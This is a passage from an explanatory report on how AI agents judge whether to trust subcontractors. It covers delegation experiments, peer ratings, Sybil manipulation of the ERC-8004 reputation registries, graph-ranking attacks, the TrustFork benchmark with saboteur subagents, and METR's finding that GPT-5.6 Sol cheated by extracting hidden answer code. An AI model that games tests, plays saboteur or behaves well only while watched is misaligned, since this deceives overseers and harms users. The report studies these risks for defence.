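A delegator choosing whom to hire has a simpler decision, since it can avoid an agent it distrusts, but it still has to decide how closely to check the one it hires. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) studied this kind of decision in 324 scenarios, each with three stages at which a model could act, for example by delegating work, checking it, helping the partner or taking over. The scenarios stated all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the other six models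 did so in 57–82%. So not all models have difficulty acting on evidence, at least when the costs are known.

The models often paid for tests that weren't worth the price. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. Some tests had no value because neither result could have changed what the model should do next.

Likewise, a single trial job would leave B ahead of the other two invoice candidates if the delegator looks only at success on hard jobs. A success would raise A's estimated success rate from 0.57 to 0.63 or C's from 0.50 to 0.67, and a failure would lower B's from 0.83 to 0.77. C would need five successes in a row to overtake B, and A would need twelve.

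A trial could still be worthwhile if it showed how a candidate behaves. The delegator could leave out a contract and see whether the candidate asks for it, or offer access to more data than the job requires. It shouldn't give too much help during the trial because, as Chu and Huang note, success under guidance is limited evidence that an agent can work alone.

### Peer ratings during group tasks

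When several agents work on one task, they can also assess each other's interim solutions. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, used these assessments to decide which agents should continue to get work. In their framework, Dynamic Reputation Filtering, a core agent picks a small team from a larger pool. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5, and each round changes the reputations of the team members:

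1. Each member proposes a solution, and the others score it. Nobody scores their own.
2. The program averages the scores, giving more weight to raters with better reputations. A rater with reputation r has a weight proportional to e^r.
3. The program compares the average score, w, with a pass mark for the task. A pass raises the member's reputation and a fail lowers it.
4. The core agent chooses the next team based on reputation, cost and a bonus for agents it has seldom tried.

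With the default settings, the formulas for step 3 are:

after a pass: new r = r + 0.1 × w × (1 − r)

after a fail: new r = r − 0.1 × w × r

If scores run from 0 to 1, a new agent's reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.54 when its solution passes with a score of 0.8. The formula for a fail appears to contain an error. Lou and colleagues intend agents to lose more reputation for worse solutions, but a new agent that fails with a score of 0.5 would lose 0.025, while one that fails with 0.1 would lose only 0.005. Replacing w with 1 − w would fix this.

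The protection against unreliable raters is also weak. A rater with a perfect reputation has only about 2.7 times the weight of one with a reputation of zero, so three raters with zero reputation could outvote it.

Lou and colleagues tested the framework with pools of 6, 12 and 18 agents. It solved 84.3%, 86.5% and 92.9% of the coding problems, compared with 80.2%, 83.1% and 88.3% for DyLAN, the strongest of the other systems. On logic puzzles, the gains over DyLAN were between 1.5 and 4.3 percentage points. Average costs were 6–14% lower, but the researchers assigned each agent's costs at random. They report no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

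All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the weak and supposedly malicious ones had the same instructions to give mostly wrong answers. The experiment suggests that peers can recognise plainly bad work, but it doesn't test agents that do good work while marking down their rivals, or agents that behave well until they have earned trust. The second omission could be serious because the framework stops checking an agent's reputation once it rises above 0.9, which would take an agent with perfect scores 16 rounds.

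The evaluators score only solution quality, so their ratings are closer to early outcome signals than to evidence about conduct. An agent that marks a doubtful step in its draft gets credit for this only if a rater happens to value it.

### Agreeable partners and legitimate refusals

When the negotiating agents could choose their own criteria, they reported relying mostly on whether a party acted consistently with its stated priorities and whether it was willing to compromise. These two criteria received 73–77% of the weight that Gemini and Grok reported, while obstruction received at most 3.3%. The reported weights suggest that a cooperative manner strongly influences the scores, though they may not match what actually drove them.

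Consistency is a doubtful guide because a saboteur that rejects every deal on the same grounds is perfectly consistent. In Grok's free-form assessments with advice, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the pragmatic agents. Their private reasoning may explain the difference, as hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability, while pragmatic agents took it as inflexibility. The difference mostly disappeared when the agents used the rubric or beta reputation, which gave them a shared definition of good conduct.

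Willingness to compromise is useful in a negotiation, where the aim is to find something that most parties can accept, but it is a much weaker sign that an agent will do other work well. An invoice checker that gives way whenever a supplier insists is bad at its job. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) hypothesises that agreeableness makes models more sycophantic, since psychologists associate the trait with avoiding conflict and giving up one's own position. A delegator that trusts a subcontractor for accepting all its corrections may be rewarding it for staying silent when the delegator is wrong.

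Models don't always prefer an agreeable partner, however. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose one of six agents for a task, based on short personality descriptions. They told the model that all six were identical in ability, tools, speed and cost. Five agents each had one strong trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism), and the sixth was balanced.

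In 150 trials, the model chose the conscientious agent 69% of the time, the open one 22% and the neurotic one 9%. It never chose the other three. It chose the open agent for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly all tasks that involved planning or solving practical problems. It chose the neurotic agent for over a third of the analytical tasks, mainly because that agent was described as noticing risks and double-checking its work. The model seems to have treated personality as a sign of ability even though the prompt ruled this out.

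In another 225 trials, Wang and colleagues gave the choosing agent a personality too. It picked an agent like itself only 11% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Conscientious agents often preferred a neurotic or open partner, reasoning that the partner would supply what they lacked.

Haiku never chose the agreeable agent in 375 trials. The agents in the negotiation study judged behaviour, whereas Haiku read a description, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The description warned that the agreeable agent was "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful", and the reasons Haiku gave suggest that this warning influenced its choices. Models may recognise the danger of agreeableness more easily when it is described than when a partner is agreeing with them. Neither study measured whether the favoured partners did better work, so Haiku could also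 have been wrong to avoid the agreeable agent. Wang and colleagues point out that human teams tend to do slightly better when their members are agreeable.

The opposite error, distrusting an agent for rightly refusing something, occurred with Gemini's rubric scores. When Gemini agents voted on acceptable offers from parties they distrusted, only 27–30% of those offers came from the saboteur, and most came from honest hard bargainers. Four of the rubric's five measures only count votes, so rejecting a bad deal can look the same as sabotage.

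In the invoice job, a subcontractor should refuse to approve a charge without a contract and refuse to send confidential data to an agent that doesn't need it. A score that counts refusals, or complaints from other agents, would penalise it for both. The delegator can avoid this by comparing each refusal with the instructions it gave, much as the beta method in the negotiation study ignored rejections unless they contradicted something the party had said or promised.

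### When the subcontractor knows it is being watched

An agent can also behave well because it knows that others are judging it. Sarker and colleagues told the saboteur that the other parties were forming opinions of it, and that it could appear cooperative by voting with the majority whenever its vote wouldn't affect the result. In the games with free-form judgement and advice, the honest agents still identified the saboteur in 97–99% of assessments when it ran on Gemini and 89–96% when it ran on Grok.

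This is encouraging, but the saboteur had to keep blocking deals to achieve its aim, which gave the others new evidence in every game. A subcontractor that wanted to misuse the invoice data would only have to do it once. Until then, it could ask sensible questions, admit its mistakes and follow every instruction. B's honesty in its one trial is therefore stronger evidence if B didn't know it was a trial.

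Reading a subcontractor's visible reasoning now offers less protection, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a model released that September describes its reasoning as harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A log of actions recorded outside the agent's control is harder to fake than visible reasoning, and the delegator can compare it with what the agent claimed to have done, as Cao and colleagues did, without needing to know the agent's reasoning.

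## Network standing in the ERC-8004 registry

A delegator that has never worked with a candidate can't check the candidate's claims against its own logs, but it can read other agents' reports. The ERC-8004 standard lets agents from different companies post and read ratings in public registries with no central operator. These registries run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. A delegator can therefore examine every rating an agent has received, but almost anyone can add one.

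### What a feedback record contains

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can transfer. The token can point to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the job, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

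A feedback record identifies the agent and the reviewer's wallet, the account that signs the record and pays the fee for adding it. The record also contains a number and up to two tags describing what the number measures, such as "uptime" or "successRate". The reviewer can link to a file with more detail, including the task and proof of payment.

The registry's only rule about who can leave feedback is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. The owner can get around this by opening another wallet. An owner with a hundred wallets can appear to be a hundred satisfied clients, which is called a Sybil attack.

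An earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required clients to get a signed authorisation from the agent before leaving feedback. The authorisation requirement would have made it harder for strangers to attack an agent with bad ratings. It would not have stopped owners from praising their own agents through other wallets, and the draft warned that Sybil attacks remained possible. The deployed registry has neither restriction, so it is exposed to both false praise and false complaints.

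A program can ask the registry for the mean of an agent's ratings from a list of reviewers that the program chooses, but the registry doesn't assign agents an official score. The standard's designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve to be on the list.

### What the registries held by May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every ERC-8004 registration and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

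| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

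Most registered agents were placeholders, but many of them still had ratings. On Base, 41% of rated agents (11,800) had no registration file. Ordinary clients seem unlikely to have found and hired so many agents that didn't advertise a service.

The ratings also use different scales. On Ethereum, the middle half of the ratings tagged "review" ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers rated out of five stars and others out of 100. Averaging a perfect 5 with a perfect 100 gives 52.5, which is wrong on either scale. On Base, 730 records listed an agent's revenue in dollars, and all 2,946 records tagged "trade" had a value of zero. The designers left the tags open so that developers could record whatever they needed, but a delegator can't combine the numbers without knowing what each reviewer meant.

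High scores can be uninformative even when the scale is clear. Of the agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, nearly all averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain. Their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated. When nearly every agent scores above 90, a score of 95 does little to help a delegator choose.

Nearly all the records lack evidence that the reviewer had hired the agent. Some reviewers may have left it out, so the researchers also looked for the kind of payment on Base that agents commonly use. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone. Some of the other 93.8% may still have been real clients who paid from a different wallet or used a free service, but a delegator can't tell which ones.

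### Why a median resists better than a mean

A mean gives an attacker a lot of power if it can enter any number it likes. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and the attacker wants to change the mean to t. Adding a rating of x makes the mean (nm + x) ÷ (n + 1). Setting this equal to t gives:

x = (n + 1)t − nm

The registry accepts ratings as large as 10^38, positive or negative, so in practice one rating can always outweigh all of an agent's others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero.

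Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the attacker could then add several ratings of 100. The number it needs is:

k = n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

Raising an agent with ten ratings from a mean of 50 to a mean of 90 takes 40 more ratings of 100 and would cost about 11 cents on Base. Most agents had very few ratings, and the researchers calculated that the median agent needed only one rating of 100 to reach 90.

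A median is safer because it ignores how extreme a rating is. If ten honest ratings lie between 80 and 95, adding −155,000 leaves the median in that range. To push it outside the range, an attacker has to add at least as many ratings as the honest reviewers did. But matching all 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost only about $4 on Base. One reviewer there had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median therefore needs a limit on how many ratings each person can contribute, which is hard to enforce when one person can have many wallets.

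The researchers compared these costs with the money that agents had earned. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to earnings, but an attacker would profit only if buyers relied on the score, and the study did not measure whether they did.

### Does a shared funder prove common control?

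A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which wallet sent it first. To look for Sybil attacks, the researchers grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same wallet, including cases where one reviewer had funded another. They combined groups that shared a funder on different blockchains, flagged the reviewers in them, and recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers' feedback.

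| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared first funder doesn't prove common control. People often buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which can pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. Two strangers who used the same exchange would then look like one person with two identities. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain that can hold and send money) as funders because many unrelated users share them, but they don't mention excluding exchange wallets. A platform that pays its new users' fees could cause the same problem.

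The payment records give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 records cited a payment, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers. The researchers conclude that citing a payment is no sign of honesty, since anyone can fill in the field. However, 669 of the 770 records contained a payment code that matched a real transaction. Since only 57 of the 770 came from unflagged reviewers, at least 612 of the matching records came from flagged ones. Those reviewers could have copied the codes or paid their own agents, but some may have been genuine customers whose wallets happened to share a funder.

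The behaviour of the largest groups is much stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. That is about three quarters of all feedback on the chain, so most of the chain's feedback is suspect even if the method wrongly flagged every other reviewer. On Ethereum, nine linked wallets wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of those records gave a score of 100. Customers of the same exchange would be unlikely to behave like this by chance.

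The method can also miss attacks if an operator funds each wallet from a different exchange or uses a smart contract. On Base, the researchers traced 80 wallets to one operator that had funded them through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and only one of the wallets made any transactions afterwards. Because the method excludes contracts, the flagged percentages don't include these wallets unless another link connects them.

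A single wallet can also dominate the feedback. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents in the registry and found that one address had written 645 of their 980 feedback records. The address might belong to a service that automatically checks whether agents respond, since "liveness" was a common tag, and Liu warns against treating concentrated feedback as proof of malice. An honest service would be useful, but its 645 records would still come from only one reviewer.

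It is also unclear how much of the flagged feedback was meant to inflate scores. On Ethereum, it raised scores by a median of 11 points among affected agents that still had unflagged feedback. The increase was about 16 points for agents that offered a service and so had something to gain. But on BNB Smart Chain, flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. Some of it may come from attacks on rivals, and some from automated rating with no clear target.

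The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers who might not be independent. The researchers call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. Even this uncertainty is a good reason for a delegator not to count each wallet as a separate opinion.

### Repairs to the registry

The researchers recommend that the standard give each tag a fixed unit and range, replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme ratings), and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. These changes would make the scores comparable and stop a single record from deciding the result, but they wouldn't help much against a large group of fake reviewers.

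One proposed defense against fake reviewers is to tie each record to a verified payment, with the contract checking that the reviewer had paid the agent before rating it. This can be difficult because many payments on Base go through a shared escrow account, where the transaction doesn't show which agent earned the money. An owner could also pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back minus any fees, so verified payments would raise the cost of fake feedback only by the amount of those fees.

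Another suggestion is to make feedback cost more as its influence grows, for example by requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the rating. But somebody would have to settle the disputes, and honest clients might not bother to rate an agent if they had to risk money to do it.

The standard could also treat all wallets with the same funder as one reviewer. This would limit attacks like the one on BNB Smart Chain, but it would be unfair to honest customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange. A delegator can reduce this unfairness by checking whether the wallets also behaved alike before merging their reviews.

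### Ranking agents by who endorses them

Instead of trying to identify every fake reviewer, a delegator could give more weight to endorsements from agents that are themselves well endorsed. PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, works like this. It calculates an agent's score from the scores of the agents that endorse it:

score of i = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × (sum of the shares i receives from its endorsers)

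N is the number of agents, and d is usually 0.85. Each agent divides its score equally among the agents it endorses. The first term gives every agent a small score, even if nobody endorses it.

Four agents, P, Q, R and S, each start with a score of 0.25. After one round of the formula, P has 0.57, Q has 0.25, S has 0.14 and R has 0.04. Repeating the formula with the new scores changes them less each time, until they settle at the values in the third column.

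| Agent | Endorses | Score | Score after S's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Q | P | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| R | P and S | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| S | P | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Q and S have one endorsement each, but Q scores much higher because its endorsement comes from P, the top agent. S's comes from R, which has no endorsements and splits its vote between two agents.

In the last column, S has created four fake identities. It now endorses them instead of P, and they all endorse S. Each fake starts with a small score of its own and passes most of it to S, which passes most of that back to the fakes. S now scores well above P, although no honest agent has changed its endorsements.

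EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, reduces this problem by giving the starting score only to agents known to be trustworthy. If P is the only trusted agent, S scores zero however many fakes it creates, because neither P nor Q endorses it. If R is the only trusted agent, S scores 0.06 without fakes and can raise this to 0.23 by exchanging endorsements with one fake. More fakes don't raise it further, because S's group can only recirculate the score it receives from R. The scores therefore depend heavily on which agents someone chooses to trust at the start.

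*Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) proposes a version of PageRank for agents that delegate work to each other. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no official standing and is due to expire in early November 2026. Each link in the graph represents the jobs one agent has given another. A success adds 1 to the link's weight, a partial success adds 0.5, a timeout subtracts 0.2 and a failure subtracts 0.5. Each result loses half its influence every 90 days.

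Using completed jobs is better than using bare endorsements, but these weights reward busy agents too much. An agent that succeeds only half the time gains 0.25 per job on average, so 100 such jobs count for more than 20 perfect ones. If the same delegator had recently given A and B all the jobs on their records, its link to A would have a weight of 47 and its link to B only 8.5. A would receive over five times as much credit as B, mainly for easy work. The draft scores each category of job separately, but like AI-Work's separate reputations, these scores don't account for difficulty.

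The draft's protection against Sybil attacks also needs work. Hori says that new agents have no score until established agents delegate to them, but the formula gives every agent the starting score that S exploited. An agent's score is published only once it has ten job records, but fake identities could easily supply these for one another. Hori would also reduce the weight of groups whose members work only with each other and always report success. A group could avoid this by hiring one outsider or reporting an occasional failure.

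### What no ranking can prevent

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a general result about rankings of this kind. Their result concerns reputation scores that meet these conditions:

- The scores depend only on the network of links between agents.
- The names of the agents make no difference, so two agents in equivalent positions get the same score.
- The scores are not all equal in every network.

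If an attacker can create any number of identities and link them in any way, but can't create links from honest agents, then at least one agent can benefit from fake identities under any scoring method.

An attacker can copy the entire network using fake identities. The copy includes a fake top agent with the same pattern of links as the real one. The method can't use names to tell the two apart, so it must give them the same score. An attacker that ranked below the top agent then controls an identity that ties with it.

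Some defences are still possible. A method that starts from chosen agents doesn't meet the condition about names, because it can treat R and a copy of R differently. But S still raised its score under EigenTrust, so starting from chosen agents isn't enough. Cheng and Friedman also found conditions under which scores based on paths of trust from one particular agent can resist fake identities completely. Each delegator would then see its own scores, based on the agents it already trusts, instead of a single ranking for everyone.

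*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments. Each link has a capacity in money, which is the amount that one agent will risk on another. A delegator can pay a stranger only if the paths of links between them have enough spare capacity to cover the payment. Suppose honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10. Every payment from an honest agent to the group has to go through those links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk there, even if the attacker creates a thousand identities with huge capacities among themselves.

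A payment reserves capacity on every link it uses. That capacity becomes available again if the delegator is satisfied, but is permanently lost if the delegator complains. An attacker could abuse this by hiring honest agents and complaining, so the system requires it to pay honest agents and give them good feedback before it can route payments through them. The system also limits path length, and therefore how much capacity each complaint can destroy. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

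The guarantee depends on a group of trusted agents to start the network, as in EigenTrust, and on how much capacity honest agents extend to the attacker. It also limits only the amount at risk at one time, not total losses. If a delegator gives good feedback because it hasn't noticed that the work is bad, the capacity becomes available for the next payment. The bigger gap for the invoice job is that the delegator could lose 500 if a subcontractor misuses its confidential data, however little it pays for the work, and a limit on payments doesn't reduce that loss.

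### Testing a shared rating system

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a rating service called Cairn and tested it against dishonest agents. An agent can check Cairn before using a tool, a data source or another agent, and leave a rating afterwards. Cairn uses beta reputation, starting from one success and one failure, but it also reports how much evidence it has:

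confidence = n ÷ (n + k)

score = confidence × estimate + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

Here n is the weight of the evidence, which halves every three days, and k is normally 3. One rating of zero for a new agent lowers the beta estimate to 1/3, but the confidence is only 1/4, so the published score falls only to 0.46. This limits the damage from one false complaint. The confidence value also helps distinguish an unknown agent from one with a mixed record, since both may score 0.5 but only the unknown one has zero confidence.

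The researchers simulated agents that hired and rated each other, repeating each test 100 times with k set to 5. Honest agents in the simulation always knew whether an answer was correct. The dishonest ones behaved in different ways:

- **Lying.** These agents always gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified the liars almost perfectly.
- **Slander.** These agents gave wrong answers and rated everyone else zero. Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while the slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all of them as the slanderers approached half of the population.
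- **Collusion.** These agents worked properly only for members of their own group, gave each other perfect ratings and gave outsiders zero. Cairn could detect them only while they were a minority.
- **Camouflage.** These agents gave correct answers at first and then switched to wrong ones. Cairn caught 95% of them during the normal run and the rest when the researchers extended it.

Cairn can therefore handle dishonest raters as long as most raters are honest. An open registry can't guarantee an honest majority if new identities cost almost nothing. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback, so if most of those flags are right, honest reviewers were already in the minority. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, but this would help only if an attacker can't easily get many keys.

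How well liars were detected also depended on how agents chose their partners. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a system catches every liar and flags nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher-scoring partners without excluding anyone. It fell to 0.07 when they hired only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. The liars stopped getting work, so nobody produced new evidence against them and the old evidence faded.

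A low detection score doesn't mean clients were getting wrong answers, since a lying agent can't do harm while nobody hires it. But the same rule shuts out new agents, whose confidence scores are zero. A delegator could avoid this by occasionally giving low-rated or unknown agents a small job whose answer it already knows. For the invoice work, it could use invented invoices so no confidential data is at risk.

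Fast forgetting also lets an agent's bad score recover while it does nothing. Under Cairn's normal settings, an agent with 20 recent ratings of zero has a score of about 0.10. After 15 days of inactivity, its score rises to 0.48 and the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.17. A careful delegator would see from the low confidence that there is little current evidence, but it wouldn't know that the agent had failed 20 times unless it looked up the history. A three-day half-life may suit an online tool that breaks and gets repaired, but it seems much too short for judging whether an agent is honest.

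### Popularity and gossip

Endorsements can mislead even when nobody is cheating, because agents may endorse others for reasons unrelated to their work. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, users can vote for each other's comments. Chard and colleagues took three comments from each of 5,000 active agents there and had a language model rate their quality. The ratings had almost no correlation with the number of votes. Agents with low-quality comments had a median total of 117 points on the site, and those with high-quality comments had 116.

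These scores are only one model's ratings of three comments, although a second model's ratings were broadly similar. An agent that writes good comments also may not be good at a job. Still, the votes seem to have measured something other than quality, and a delegator that used them to choose a subcontractor would probably do little better than one that chose at random.

Agents can also pass on what they have heard about others. *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Siyue Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepuNet, a reputation system for language-model agents. Agents formed opinions from their own dealings and from gossip, then decided whom to stay connected to. Cooperative agents formed clusters and exploitative ones became isolated, so the system helped agents avoid bad partners. But the agents preferred to share positive gossip over negative. If this is common, word of mouth will tend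 to make agents look better than they are, even when no agent intends to deceive.

Warnings can also be harder to find than praise. Chard and colleagues tested whether searching with a description of a task would return the tool or data source that an agent had used for it. The right one appeared in the top five results 72% of the time if its reviews were mostly positive or mixed, but only 34% if they were mostly negative. Reports of failure tended to be worded less like the task description. An agent that searches for possible partners and sees no complaints shouldn't assume there are none.

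### What C's endorsements are worth

Counting each of C's 200 endorsements as a success in the beta formula would give C an estimate of 201 ÷ 202 = 0.995, well above B's 0.83. On Base, 200 endorsements would cost about 54 cents in fees. A correct reconciliation is worth 100 to the delegator, so it would be unwise to let such cheap endorsements decide who gets the job.

If the delegator finds on the ledger that all 200 endorsing wallets got their first funds from the same source, it should count them as at most one endorsement. Even if that endorsement counts as much as a checked success on a hard job, it raises C's estimate only to 0.67, which is still below B's. If nothing shows that the endorser ever hired C, the delegator should leave the estimate at 0.50.

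The shared funder could be an exchange, in which case C may have many independent supporters. The delegator could check whether the wallets had done anything besides endorse C, and whether any of them had paid C for work. Ten real clients with difficult invoices to reconcile would be far better evidence for C than proof that all 200 wallets belong to different people. But those clients could report only on the work they were able to check, and they might never have learned what C did with their data.

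## Verified competence, self-descriptions and brand labels

Whoever sets a test already knows the right answers, so a test result doesn't depend on what a client was able to check. But a delegator often has weaker evidence of competence than a test result, and even a good result may come from a different system than the one that will do the job. The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are:

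| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description of itself | What its owner claims | Whether the claims are true |
| A model or brand name | How similar systems perform | Whether the name is genuine, and how well this agent uses the model |
| A published benchmark score | How a model did on a standard set of tasks | Whether the job resembles those tasks |
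| A test set by the delegator | How the agent did on tasks like the job | Whether the same system will do the job |
| An attested test | How an identified system did on a test | Whether the test was hard enough |

### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a standard for passing tasks between agents from different companies. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its name, its skills and how to connect to it. As Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, the protocol treats the agent as opaque, so a delegator doesn't learn which model the agent runs on, what tools it uses or how it plans its work.

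An agent's owner writes its list of skills, and other agents read the list when deciding where to send a task. Ghumare describes the examples in this list as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The protocol standardises cards, tasks, messages and results but does not test whether an agent is good at the skills it lists, so a poor invoice checker can publish the same card as an excellent one.

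An agent's owner can sign its card. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, the signature lets a client detect whether someone has altered or replaced the card. This protects an honest agent from impostors, but it doesn't show that the card's claims are true.

A missing or faulty card isn't good evidence against an agent either. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, but software that follows the standard could read only ten of the cards. As with the mostly empty registrations in ERC-8004, many owners seem to have put little effort into describing their agents.

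### How labels affect who gets the work

A model's name seems more informative than a list of skills because other people have already tested the model, though a delegator usually sees only a label, which could be false. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affect a delegator's choices.

In the TrustFork benchmark, a delegator has four subcontractors and a routine computer task that contains a hidden risk, such as installing harmful software. The delegator can't change any files itself, so it has to decide which subcontractors to consult and which to let act. One of the four has private instructions to ignore the risk, go along with it or try to gain more control. The other three serve the user.

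The labels gave each subcontractor's model name, its tier (a company's leading model or a cheaper one) or whether it belonged to the same model family as the delegator. Some labels were true, some were false, and some tasks had no labels. The researchers made 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, or 1,890 tasks. They used eight models as delegators, two each from OpenAI, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Each model ran in one or more of three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and subcontractors. The resulting 16 systems produced 27,826 valid runs.

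These results come from the eight systems that used a harness called OpenCode:

| What happened | Label changed | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegator received the risky response | Family | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky response determined what was done | Family | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| The delegator consulted the risky subcontractor first | Tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| The delegator adopted the risky response despite contrary evidence | Model name | 58.0% | 69.9% |

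The last row is the study's closest measure of how often a label outweighs better evidence. The rate was 58% with true model names and about 12 percentage points higher with swapped names. Across all 16 systems and every kind of label, delegators acted on a contradicted response in 72% of cases on average, with a range of 48–100%. Most of this failure therefore doesn't depend on false labels. It resembles the negotiation experiment, where agents usually knew who the saboteur was but didn't use that knowledge.

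The tasks with true labels used different groups of models from the tasks with false labels, which could explain some of the large increase in the first row. In one example, the true labels described models from four families, while the false ones described four copies of a single model. The 72% average may also rest on few cases for some systems, since Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which a risky subcontractor kept control after another had contradicted it.

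Delegators also favoured their own model family. When the four subcontractors came from different families, the one really from the delegator's family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would give it. This preference could make checking less effective. When a subcontractor corrected a risky response from its own family, the delegator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family.

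With MiniMax-M3 as the delegator, proving that the labels were genuine increased the harm left at the end of the task in all three harnesses, though only very slightly in one. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the proof making the risky subcontractor's label more credible. The danger in TrustFork came from a subcontractor's private instructions, which even a genuine model name doesn't reveal.

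Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results compared, but the harm left at the end rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Hiding them also removes some useful information, because a genuine name helps to predict performance. In every model family, the cheaper model was slower than the leading one to change course after contrary evidence.

The harness can matter as much as the model. On a scale from 0 (complete work) to 100 (useless work), MiniMax-M3 averaged 15 in OpenCode and 51 in another harness. A delegator therefore can't tell how well a candidate will work from its model alone, even if it is certain which model the candidate uses.

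### A benchmark score that depends on cheating

A benchmark measures performance instead of relying on a brand name, but somebody has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

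GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
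|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The same results can produce different scores depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solving 50 honestly, failing 30 and cheating on 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester discards those 20 attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

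The differences were much larger in METR's test because a time horizon of this length depends on a few very long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it believes the model isn't far ahead of its rivals, based on other evidence.

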